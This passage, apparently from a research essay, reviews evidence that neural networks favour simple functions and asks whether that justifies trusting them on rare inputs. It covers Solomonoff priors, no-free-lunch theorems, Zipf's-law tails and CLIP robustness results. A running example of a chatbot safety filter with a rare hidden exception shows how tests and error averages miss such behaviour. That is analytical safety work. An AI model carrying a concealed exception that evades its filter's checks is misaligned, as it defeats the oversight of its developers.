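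The closest thing to a language for a neural network is its architecture. Wilson measures a function's complexity relative to the architecture, so a function is simple if that architecture can express it compactly. Nobody would build an architecture with the exception filter as a basic instruction, because people know from experience which rules turn out to be useful. That knowledge is about the world, and no theorem about description length supplies it. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

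The most ambitious attempt at a universal simplicity prior is Solomonoff prediction, an idealized method for predicting the next bit of a sequence. The prior probability of a string is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over the minimal programs whose output begins with that string, where l is a program's length in bits. These lengths depend on the choice of universal programming language. Defenders reply that two priors built on different universal languages will almost surely converge on the same predictions as the data accumulate, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. No algorithm can compute a Solomonoff prior, so defenders propose using computable approximations.

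Neth argues that the two replies don't work together, because computable approximations aren't guaranteed to converge. The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable prior, one can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the prior is. Its probability at least halves with every bit, so the prior gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. If they do, they needn't converge, and at least one of them must give some probability to the two reaching maximal disagreement on the same evidence.

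A defender might say the approximations are only tools for reporting an uncomputable prior that the reasoner really holds. Neth doubts that any physical reasoner, human or artificial, could hold such a prior.

The dilemma itself may not matter much for the filters. They have a finite number of possible inputs, and a computable prior can give every function on a finite set positive probability, so Putnam's construction doesn't apply. The underlying problem with language remains, because convergence comes from data and the filters differ only where data are missing. Neth similarly says that after any finite number of observations of emeralds, long-run convergence gives no reason to predict green over grue.

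### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, state the difficulty in its most general form. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tried six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Any pair of predictions is entirely right in one of the four possible outcomes, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected error is 1/2 for every method, including methods that prefer complicated rules.

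Critics point out that this weighting makes learning impossible by assumption. If every labeling of the untried kinds is equally likely, the six bowls carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that Wolpert gave no good reason for equal weights. They defend the weaker claim that any method that turns data into predictions by a fixed rule does badly in some situation where another method does well.

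In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, an algorithm performs well if it puts its weight on the functions that tend to be correct. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) distinguishes relative from absolute justification on this basis. An algorithm can be justified relative to a class of functions, in that it does well compared with the best function in the class, but no class is justified absolutely.

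Wolpert measured error only on inputs outside the training set, whereas most learning theory averages over all inputs, including those in the training set. Wolpert's measure is more relevant for rare inputs, because they hardly affect an average over all inputs.

### The case for a general preference

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, accept the theorems but deny that they matter much in practice. Nearly all possible data sets are incompressible, and on those no learner can do much better than guessing. Real data sets tend to be compressible. To show this, they used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular and image data sets, counting the size of the compressed network in the total. For most of the data sets, the total was far smaller than a direct list of the labels, which would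 be extremely unlikely if the labels were random.

Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the pictures. Engineers designed these networks for photographs, in which nearby pixels are related, but here the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. The networks still did well, and a bound computed from their compressed size came close to their actual test error. The researchers conclude that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the success. The bound shows that compressibility was enough to guarantee the performance, but not that compressibility caused it.

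Wilson recommends what he calls a soft inductive bias, a large class of functions with a preference for the simple ones. His running example is a polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. The penalty pushes the higher coefficients towards zero if the data lie on a line, but the polynomial can still use them if the data have more structure. On three test problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one, at every size of training set. Goldblum and colleagues got a similar result by mixing the outputs of two image networks, a smaller one that was better on small data sets and a larger one that was better on large data sets, with a penalty for departing from the smaller network.

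This is decent evidence that the preference is useful well beyond the problems for which engineers designed these networks. It is evidence about the world, however, which is the kind of support Sterkenburg and colleagues say the argument needs. One possible source of support they consider is the assumption that the world is simple. They find this too general to explain much, and using it to explain the success of machine learning would be circular if that success is also the evidence for it.

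They are more open to the idea that some of the simplicity comes from people, who decide what to record, how to classify it and what to include in a data set. A more modest option is to defend the preference one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have particular statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to finding. Teney and colleagues report that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but a poor match for some other tasks, including some with tabular data. This is compatible with the airline result, since a network can do well on a table without having the best bias for it, but it suggests that the right amount of simplicity varies by task.

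### Where the evidence runs out

Even if Goldblum and colleagues and Wilson are right that simple functions that fit real data tend to be correct, the evidence for this consists of test errors and compressed sizes, which rare inputs hardly affect. Suppose there are 1,000 data sets of a million examples each, and that in each problem an input has a 1 in 134 million chance of falling in a region where the simplest rule that fits is wrong. Together, the data sets would contain about seven examples from such regions. If the simplest rule failed on all of them, the overall error would rise by about seven in a billion. The track record would therefore be nearly the same whether the simplest rule always failed in such regions or never did.

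The success of simple rules on every kind of input so far is some reason to think they will probably work on the next kind, but all of those inputs were common enough for somebody to measure. If part of the simplicity comes from how people collect data, there is a specific reason to expect rare inputs to differ. Someone collecting pictures of road signs might discard a picture of a sign with a wasps' nest on it as unusable, and the remaining pictures would then follow a simpler rule than the signs on the road do.

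Even if the data were simple, that wouldn't settle how a network behaves on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner can't learn and OOD or adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails. A network can learn a problem well by their standard and still fail on such inputs.

A developer can get some direct evidence by leaving a common kind of input out of the training set and then testing the network on it. Repeating this with enough kinds of input would give an estimate of how often the simple rule carries over to inputs missing from the training set. The estimate would apply only to kinds of input that somebody had thought of and could collect in quantity, and the wasps' nest meets neither condition.

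## Evidence that networks favour simple functions

Experimenters can test the premise that training favours simple functions by producing a very large number of networks and recording which functions they compute. The premise can hold whether or not simple functions are usually right. Experimenters have run this test on untrained networks with random weights and on trained networks.

### The parameter-function map

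The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function they produce. An untrained network has a simplicity bias if each simple function comes from a larger share of the possible weight settings than each complex one.

A hypothetical network with a single neuron is small enough that every setting of its parameters can be checked. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is positive. If w₁ and w₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and c can be −½ or ½, there are 18 settings. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, "always yes" and "always no" each come from four settings, and ten others, including "x₁ or x₂", come from one each. The remaining four never occur, including "x₁ and x₂", which seems just as simple as "x₁ or x₂".

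Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, gave a general reason why the most probable outputs of an input–output map tend to be simple. Applied to networks, their argument starts with a short program that runs through every setting of the weights and lists the resulting functions with their probabilities. A standard coding method then gives each function f a code word of about 1 + log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so more probable functions get shorter words. A function with a probability of one in a thousand gets a word of about 11 bits. The program and the code word together describe the function, and the program is short, so the function's shortest description can't be much longer than its code word. A function that needs a long description must therefore have a low probability.

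The version that experimenters use has an estimate in place of the Kolmogorov complexity K, usually from a compression method:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity estimate among those outputs. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function with an estimated complexity of 30 bits has a probability of at most about one in a billion.

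The argument holds only if the map itself has a short description, since otherwise the program that makes the list would be long. A network's architecture usually meets this condition, because a few lines of code can specify it. Dingle and colleagues also tried a map built from a large random matrix, which takes many bits to describe. Some of its outputs were far more probable than others, but the probable ones weren't especially simple.

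The bound doesn't establish that a network has any bias, because it would also hold if all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits were equally probable. It is only an upper bound, so a simple function can be very improbable, like "x₁ and x₂" in the one-neuron network. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a sign of simplicity bias.

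Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, looked at where these outputs come from. They compared two symmetric folds of a short RNA strand, both with the same estimated complexity. One was about 560 times as probable as the other, which contained isolated bonds that RNA rarely forms. The general explanation is that a map can be bad at producing a particular simple pattern. They also showed that outputs far below the bound have little total probability. Those at least ten bits below it have a combined probability of roughly 1/512, up to a constant factor that is unknown in the theory.

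This means the argument from simplicity to trust works only if the function the designers wanted has a short description and the architecture is good at producing that function.

### Random networks on strings of seven bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested whether a real network has the bias that the bound allows. Their network took seven bits as input and gave a yes/no answer. It had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each (a ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0), and it could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

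Researchers drew random weights for a network up to 10 billion times and counted how often the network produced each function. If all functions had been equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in a billion billion. But some functions appeared many times. The shape of the weight distribution made little difference.

The probabilities closely followed Zipf's law, under which the second most probable item has half the probability of the first, the third has a third, and so on. Their formula for the function in place r is

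P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r).

The most probable function therefore has a probability of about 1.1%, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude from the first function to the last. Most of that range is extrapolated, although people sometimes quote it as a measurement. Ten billion samples can detect probabilities down to about one in ten billion, eight orders of magnitude below the top of the curve. The rest of the range is based on the assumption that the curve continues in the same way.

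Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether the probable functions were simple by taking 100 million samples and scoring each function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. They got similar results when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and by how easily a change in the input changes the output. The measures correlated with each other but differed in which regularities they picked up, and the researchers left open which best matches regularity in the real world.

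For a larger test, they used a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 photographs. The same set of 1,000 labels would repeat too rarely to estimate probabilities by counting, so they used an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. They also needed a different measure of complexity, the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a differently labelled input very close by. Across the 250 labellings they sampled, simpler labellings again had higher probabilities.

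Later researchers have reported simplicity bias in many other systems. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists protein structures, financial time series and deep neural networks among them.

### Whether training keeps the bias

Random weights are only the starting point of training, and gradient descent could in principle lead mostly to functions that random weights rarely produce. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this most directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). They compared the probability that training ends at a given function with that function's posterior probability from Bayes' rule.

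In their main experiment, a network had to sort pictures of handwritten digits into odd and even. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and was trained on 10,000 pictures. To estimate the first probability, they trained a million copies from different random starting weights, stopped each copy as soon as it made no training errors, and recorded its answers on 100 test pictures. They counted two copies as computing the same function if all 100 answers matched.

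To estimate the posterior, they used the fact that the outputs of a very wide random network on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, called a Gaussian process. This let them condition on the training labels and draw a million sets of answers for the test pictures directly, instead of trying random weights until a network fit 10,000 pictures, which wasn't feasible.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers. The two methods gave the common functions probabilities that were mostly within a factor of ten of each other, and the same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both. The average error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior. Picking at random among the functions that fit would give three or fewer errors with a probability of about one in 10²⁵.

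Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere, and with convolutional networks and LSTMs (an older design for sequences). They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map rather than from SGD. Functions with higher posterior probability also tended to have lower critical sample ratios, so the shared preference was at least partly for simplicity.

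The agreement may be less remarkable than it sounds. The researchers also noticed that errors on different test pictures were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for single pictures gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Two methods with similar error rates on the same few difficult pictures would then automatically give similar probabilities for the common functions.

Some differences between the two methods matter for rare failures. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior's probability but only 97.7% of the trained networks. So about one trained network in 43 computed a function that never appeared among a million draws from the posterior. The researchers could also sample only functions with few errors. They calculated posterior probabilities for functions with many errors, but they only conjecture that training makes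 those functions equally improbable.

Training settings also affected the results. With one common variant of SGD, raising the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and larger steps reversed part of this increase. The gap between the posterior and the trained networks was largest when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The posterior's average error was then 5.8%, and the trained networks' was 13.4%. The functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. The researchers suggest that the bias dominates training only when it is strong enough to outweigh the other influences on where training ends, and noisy labels weaken it.

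An exception as rare as the one in the chatbot filter had less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing among the 100 test pictures, so the researchers would almost certainly have missed it.

### The bias depends on the design

Nearly all the networks in these experiments used ReLU activations. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Yang and Salman that the bias fades in deep networks with S-shaped activations such as tanh when the random weights are large. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) studied this more systematically. They gave networks of many designs random weights, evaluated each one on a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern, which is a greyscale picture when there are two inputs.

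They used three measures. The first splits the pattern into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave. A pattern with 90% of its weight on frequency 1 and 10% on frequency 10 would score

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.

The second does the same with polynomials of increasing order instead of waves, and the third is a Lempel-Ziv measure. All three correlated closely.

ReLU networks scored low at every depth and with weights of every size, and virtually none of the random samples was an exception. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Other parts of the design also shifted the preferred level:

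| Effect on complexity | Parts of the design |
|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar activations, small weights, layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside a layer), residual connections (which let a signal skip a layer) |
| None | Width of the layers, size of the bias terms |
| Higher | Other activations, large weights, depth, multiplying internal signals together |

Teney and colleagues conclude that networks have no inherent simplicity bias. Each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which is low for popular architectures. To show that it need not be low, they built a network that represents all frequencies equally when its weights are random, so its functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless.

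The claim that neural networks favour simple functions describes the designs people have chosen to keep, so a developer who adopts a new component can't assume the claim still holds.

In the follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues let an algorithm design new activations instead of measuring the bias of existing ones. Each activation was a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the network's error on examples held out from training. They measured the complexity of the trained networks by total variation, the sum of all the changes in the output along a straight line from one training example to another.

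For classifying images, the algorithm hardly improved on ReLU. When it started from a ReLU, it arrived at a curve very much like GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many modern networks already use. The researchers then kept the same images but had the network output the category number directly, so that a picture of a seven should produce a value close to 7. On this task the new activations were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Even a statement like "simple functions suit images" is therefore too general, because only the format of the answer had changed.

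On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks mostly did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. According to Teney and colleagues, this is because a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can require an abrupt change in the answer. They also warn that complexity doesn't fully explain accuracy, because on photographs of house numbers, networks with different activations had different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

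### Low frequencies first

Spectral bias is a related tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a function, which vary slowly with the input, before the high-frequency parts. If the target is a long wave with a fine ripple on top, the network usually learns the wave first and may miss the ripple if training stops early. Teney and colleagues distinguish this from their own finding because spectral bias mixes the effects of the architecture with those of gradient descent, whereas their finding concerns networks with random weights, which haven't been through gradient descent. An abrupt exception in a small region is mostly high-frequency, so spectral bias suggests that a network would learn it late. But with enough training networks can fit even random labels, so they could still learn the exception eventually.

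### Transformers and sensitivity

Language models are transformers, which seem to have an overall simplicity bias even though some of their parts raise complexity. Layer normalization and residual connections lower it, while attention layers raise it by multiplying internal signals together. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already tend to generate sequences of low complexity. Teney and colleagues later reported the same for random transformers, and found that changes to the architecture can raise or lower the complexity.

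*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel, Kanade and Blunsom, 2022) compares transformers with LSTMs in more detail, using a measure called sensitivity. This is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped one at a time, averaged over inputs. Random transformers were more biased towards low-sensitivity functions than random LSTMs were. In training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended up with functions of lower sensitivity. On sparse functions, which depend on only a few input bits, transformers generalized almost perfectly even when some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

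This is good evidence for a bias, but sensitivity is nearly blind to rare exceptions. The plain filter from the chatbot example has a sensitivity of exactly 1, because only the first of its 40 features ever matters. For the exception filter, 28 features matter on a request that matches the pattern, and two matter on a request that misses it by one feature. Such requests are so uncommon that the average rises only to about

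1 + 54/134,217,728 ≈ 1.0000004.

The parity function, which outputs "yes" if an odd number of the 40 features are "yes", has a one-line description but a sensitivity of 40, the highest possible. It is simpler than the exception filter by description length, because the exception filter has to specify a pattern of 27 features. But the exception filter is far simpler by sensitivity, and almost indistinguishable from the plain filter. A network with a strong bias towards low sensitivity might therefore have almost no bias towards one filter over the other.

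### Stronger and weaker bias in the same image model

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) worked with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They used three versions of its image-processing part, two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and a vision transformer. To strengthen the bias, they smoothed the ReLUs in the convolutional networks and scaled down the layer normalization in the transformer. They then trained the models further on standard sets of labelled photographs.

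Total variation, the measure from the 2025 activation study, was of little use. For ResNet-50, it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 however smooth the activations were. Chang and colleagues argue that such measures can't tell a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. Their alternative divides the model's sensitivity to coarse, low-frequency changes in an image by its sensitivity to fine, high-frequency ones. For ResNet-50, this ratio rose from 1.59 with ordinary ReLUs to 2.42 with the smoothest activations.

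A stronger simplicity bias made performance somewhat better on out-of-distribution photographs but much worse against most deliberate attacks. The researchers tested ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures in the same ten categories as its training data, and on pictures altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels in the direction that most increases the model's error.

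| ResNet-50 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 90.2% | 41.2% |
| Smoother activations (stronger bias) | 92.3% | 26.6% |

The vision transformer showed the same conflict. Its accuracy under PGD was 17.3% at the strongest bias setting and 32.5% at the weakest. Chang and colleagues suggest that classifying attacked pictures correctly requires more complicated boundaries between categories. Part of the effect might also come from the attack, since PGD follows the model's gradients and smoother activations could make those easier to follow.

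The best amount of smoothing was different for other unfamiliar pictures. On pictures with added noise, blur or fog, ResNet-50 did best on average with moderate smoothing, and with more it did worse than the original. On photographs from wildlife cameras, slight smoothing gave the best average score, but ResNet-50 improved only on familiar pictures. Its score on out-of-distribution ones fell from 27.4 to 27.0.

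A stronger simplicity bias therefore does not always make a network safer on unusual inputs. A developer who tuned its strength on new photographs would have made this model easier to attack.

### How well the measures agree

The studies all use the word "simplicity", but they measured different things:

| Study | Networks | Measure of simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues | Random, on seven bits and on photographs | Lempel-Ziv, formula size, sensitivity, critical sample ratio |
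| Mingard and colleagues | Trained, mostly on small images | Critical sample ratio |
| Teney and colleagues, 2024 | Random, of many designs | Frequency, polynomial order, Lempel-Ziv |
| Teney and colleagues, 2025 | Trained, on images and tables | Total variation |
| Chang and colleagues | CLIP, trained further | Ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity |

In small networks with random weights, the measures mostly agree. That is reassuring about the general pattern, but measures that correlate across very different functions may still disagree about two similar ones. The CLIP results show how easily the agreement can fail. Even with the new measure, it is hard to say which ResNet has the stronger bias. Chang and colleagues describe the deeper ResNet-101 as more strongly biased before the further training, but afterwards its ratio was 0.57, about a third of ResNet-50's.

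All but the description-based measures are also averages over inputs, or over paths between inputs. Like an average error rate, they have the weakness that a change of behaviour in a very small region of input space hardly affects them.

### The distance to frontier language models

The evidence that networks favour simple functions is strong for small networks of standard design, and weaker for the systems people most want to trust. Training matches the posterior most closely in networks that make no errors on 10,000 pictures with two possible labels. A language model never gets all of its training data right, because it predicts tokens that the preceding text doesn't fully determine. A posterior that keeps only error-free functions therefore has no direct counterpart for language models. Mingard and colleagues saw a gap open between training and the posterior when they randomized a fifth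 of the labels, which suggests that this difference could matter.

After a language model learns to predict text, developers also train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. The argument behind the bound requires a map with a short description, and a map that starts from billions of trained weights doesn't have one. A version of the bound would still hold if complexity were measured relative to those weights. A plan that would take pages to describe from scratch might then count as simple, because the model has already learned most of what the description needs.

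## How much probability is left on complex functions

Small networks of ordinary design favour simple functions, but that alone does not justify trusting them on rare inputs. An enormous number of functions misbehave on such inputs, so their combined probability could be significant even if each one is unlikely. Developers therefore need to know the residual probability, which is the total that a simplicity prior, or the posterior after training, leaves on complex functions.

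### Individual functions and totals

A network can be more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one and still be more likely than not to compute a complex function, because there are so many more complex functions.

The same thing happens with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is also about as simple as a sequence can be. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is only about 1 in 10²², so nobody will ever see it. Exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time, because there are about 10²⁸ such sequences.

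The number of functions grows with complexity in a similar way. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have a complexity of K bits, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. If each of these functions has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the total for that level of complexity is proportional to

2ᴷ × 2⁻ᴷ = 1,

whatever K is. For functions of seven-bit strings, complexity runs from about 0 to about 128 bits, so each level has a little under 1% of the probability. A particular function of 10 bits is then about 10³³ times as probable as a particular function of 120 bits, and a random network is still as likely to land above 64 bits as below.

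This balance is sensitive to the strength of the bias. Suppose a function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures that strength. The total probability at each complexity level is then proportional to 2^((1 − α)K), which grows with complexity if α is below 1 and shrinks if α is above 1.

| α | A 0-bit function compared with a 128-bit one | Where half of the probability lies |
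|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 × 10³⁴ times as probable | In the ten most complex levels |
| 1 | 3 × 10³⁸ times as probable | Above 64 bits |
| 1.1 | 2 × 10⁴² times as probable | In the ten simplest levels |

In all three rows, each simple function is vastly more probable than each complex one, but a random network is likely to compute a simple function only if α is 1.1.

In real networks, even the claim about individual functions is only a strong tendency. Mingard and colleagues looked at five-bit inputs and the function that answers "yes" when the last two bits are equal. This is a very simple function, but it never appeared among 100 million random networks. After training on 16 of the 32 possible strings, the networks also weren't very good at predicting its other values. (They did learn the seven-bit version of the rule well from 100 of the 128 strings.)

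### Random networks with a weaker bias

The size of the random weights hardly affects the simplicity bias of ReLU networks, so it is hard to use them to show that this bias, and not some other property of networks, is responsible for good predictions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues avoided this problem by using tanh activations. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and varied its standard deviation from 1 to 8.

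In a deep tanh network, large weights push the signals from similar inputs further apart at each layer. As the depth, the layer width and the spread of the weights all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent, and all 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits become equally probable. Raising the spread therefore moves the network towards having no bias.

The network had ten layers of 40 neurons and gave a yes/no answer for each seven-bit string. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function each one produced. They then added up the probabilities of the functions at each level of complexity.

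With a spread of 1, the total was nearly the same at every level. A ReLU network gave almost identical results. With a spread of 8, complex functions had nearly all of the probability. Yet the bias towards individual simple functions was still huge. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, which has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸:

10²⁵ × 3 × 10⁻³⁹ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

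A function that improbable would almost certainly not appear in 100 million samples, so the figure of 10²⁵ is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a line to the complexity levels that did appear and extended it to the simplest ones. A five-bit version gives some support for this, because the network with a spread of 8 did produce the simplest functions there, and the totals rose exponentially with complexity.

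The evidence for the nearly flat distribution at a spread of 1 is stronger, because measuring the total for a level only requires counting the samples in it, even if each sample is a different function.

To test how the spread affects trained networks, the researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 strings until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, networks with a spread of 1 made clearly fewer errors than those with a spread of 8. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. The function that training found most often with a spread of 1 was typically simpler than the target, while training with a spread of 8 typically found functions more complex than the target.

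So a network can be strongly biased towards each simple function and still overfit. From the ratio of 10²⁵ alone, we would have expected it not to overfit.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They drew 20,000 random settings for a larger ten-layer network and used the critical sample ratio to measure the complexity of its answers on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Raising the spread from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more probable. Trained networks with larger spreads also made more errors on new digits and on small colour photographs. Because these systems were too large to calculate how the data would change the distribution, the researchers rely on the resemblance to the seven-bit case.

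According to the abstract, the bias of ordinary networks "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions, but the measurements only support an approximate balance. If α were 0.99, the most complex level would have only about 2.4 times the total probability of the simplest, which would be easy to mistake for a flat distribution. The Lempel-Ziv measure also stretches the upper end of the complexity scale. It gives some 128-bit strings a complexity of 179, although a program that simply contains the string needs little more than 128 bits. Two other measures, based on the share of "yes" answers and the size of the smallest logical formula, gave the same broad contrast between the two spreads, but their curves differed in detail.

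The seven-bit results also don't show how far the flat distribution extends in larger systems. The chatbot filter has 40 features, and most functions of 40 features take about a trillion bits to describe. A network with a million 16-bit weights can't compute a function that takes much more than 16 million bits, because its weights describe the function. If the distribution were flat up to that limit, functions of under 1,000 bits would have a total probability of about 1 in 16,000 before training.

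### Adding up the tail under Zipf's law

Another way to estimate the probability left on complex functions is to sum the Zipf curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to their random networks. On this curve, the function ranked r out of 2¹²⁸ has probability 1 / (128 ln 2 × r).

Consider the functions from place R to place 2R. The sum of 1/r over these places is about ln 2, so their total probability is

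ln 2 / (128 ln 2) = 1/128.

Each doubling of the rank therefore covers the same share of the probability, and there are 128 doublings from the first rank to the last. The first 64 cover the 2⁶⁴ most likely functions, so about half of the probability is on the remaining functions.

| Number of likeliest functions | Share of the total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 26% |
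| 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) | 50% |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 78% |

This is much the same result as the flat distribution over complexity. If the ranking follows complexity, a function of K bits has a rank of about 2ᴷ, so each doubling of the rank corresponds to one more bit. *Complexity vs Energy* (2013) uses this connection in the other direction to explain Zipf's law, by assuming that the ranking follows Kolmogorov complexity and that probabilities fall off as in an ideal simplicity prior.

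Under Zipf's law, functions that never appeared in a sample of 10 billion random networks would still have about 78% of the probability, so the next network would usually compute a function that wasn't in the sample.

The figure of one half depends on the extrapolated part of the curve. Valle Pérez and colleagues took the close fit, which needed no adjustable parameters, as a sign that the law holds there too. But the total is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the probability were proportional to 1/rᵃ instead of 1/r, the share outside the 2⁶⁴ most likely functions would be about 1% for a = 1.1 and about 99% for a = 0.9. The samples could probably rule out either value for the first hundred million ranks, but not a bend in the curve beyond them.

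There is some evidence of such a bend. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) includes a test of a perceptron, a single-neuron network, with five input bits. It can compute so few functions that a sample can cover them all, and their probabilities departed from Zipf's law at the far end of the ranking. A single neuron can compute only some of the functions of its inputs, so this result may not carry over to deeper networks.

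Mingard and colleagues could sample the whole distribution for a ten-layer network only with four-bit inputs, which allow 65,536 functions. With a spread of 1, some functions had a probability far below the average of 1 in 65,536. Some functions must fall below the average in any biased network, because the extra probability on simple functions comes from other functions.

The measured total probability at each level of complexity is therefore better evidence of a heavy tail than Zipf's law. These totals don't give the probability of any particular complex function, but that isn't needed to know how much probability is left on complex functions overall.

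### The tail of an ideal simplicity prior

Perhaps the heavy tail is a defect of random networks, and a better simplicity prior would leave almost no probability on complex functions. The usual ideal is the universal prior behind Solomonoff prediction, which gives each object a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. These probabilities add up to at most 1 over infinitely many objects, so the total probability at each level of complexity must eventually shrink as complexity grows.

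The probability left on complex functions shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose we number the objects, such as functions, in some computable order. For each n, let N be the first place in the list after which the remaining objects have a total probability below 2⁻ⁿ. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, notes that N grows faster than any computable function of n.

No program can take any n and compute a place N in the list after which the total prior probability is less than 2⁻ⁿ. If one could, N + 1 would have a short description, which is to run that program on n and add 1. Describing n takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits, so the prior probability of N + 1 would be at least a constant times 1/n². For large n, that is far more than 2⁻ⁿ, which contradicts the bound because N + 1 comes after N.

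*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) shows that the tail of any distribution a program can compute is at most a constant times the tail of the universal prior. For example, one such distribution has a tail of 1/log₂(N + 2) after place N, which doesn't fall below one in a thousand until about place 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The tail of the universal prior is at least as heavy as this one, apart from a constant factor.

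The theorem shows that even under the ideal universal prior, an exponential penalty on the complexity of each function doesn't make the total probability of complex functions exponentially small. It doesn't give that total for a real network. A network is computable, so it can't have exactly the universal prior, as Mingard and colleagues point out, and on a finite set of inputs it can compute only finitely many functions.

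### What the training data remove

Networks are trained before they are deployed, and the training data mostly removes the complex functions, since a function with a true error of ε gets all m training examples right with a probability of only (1 − ε)ᵐ.

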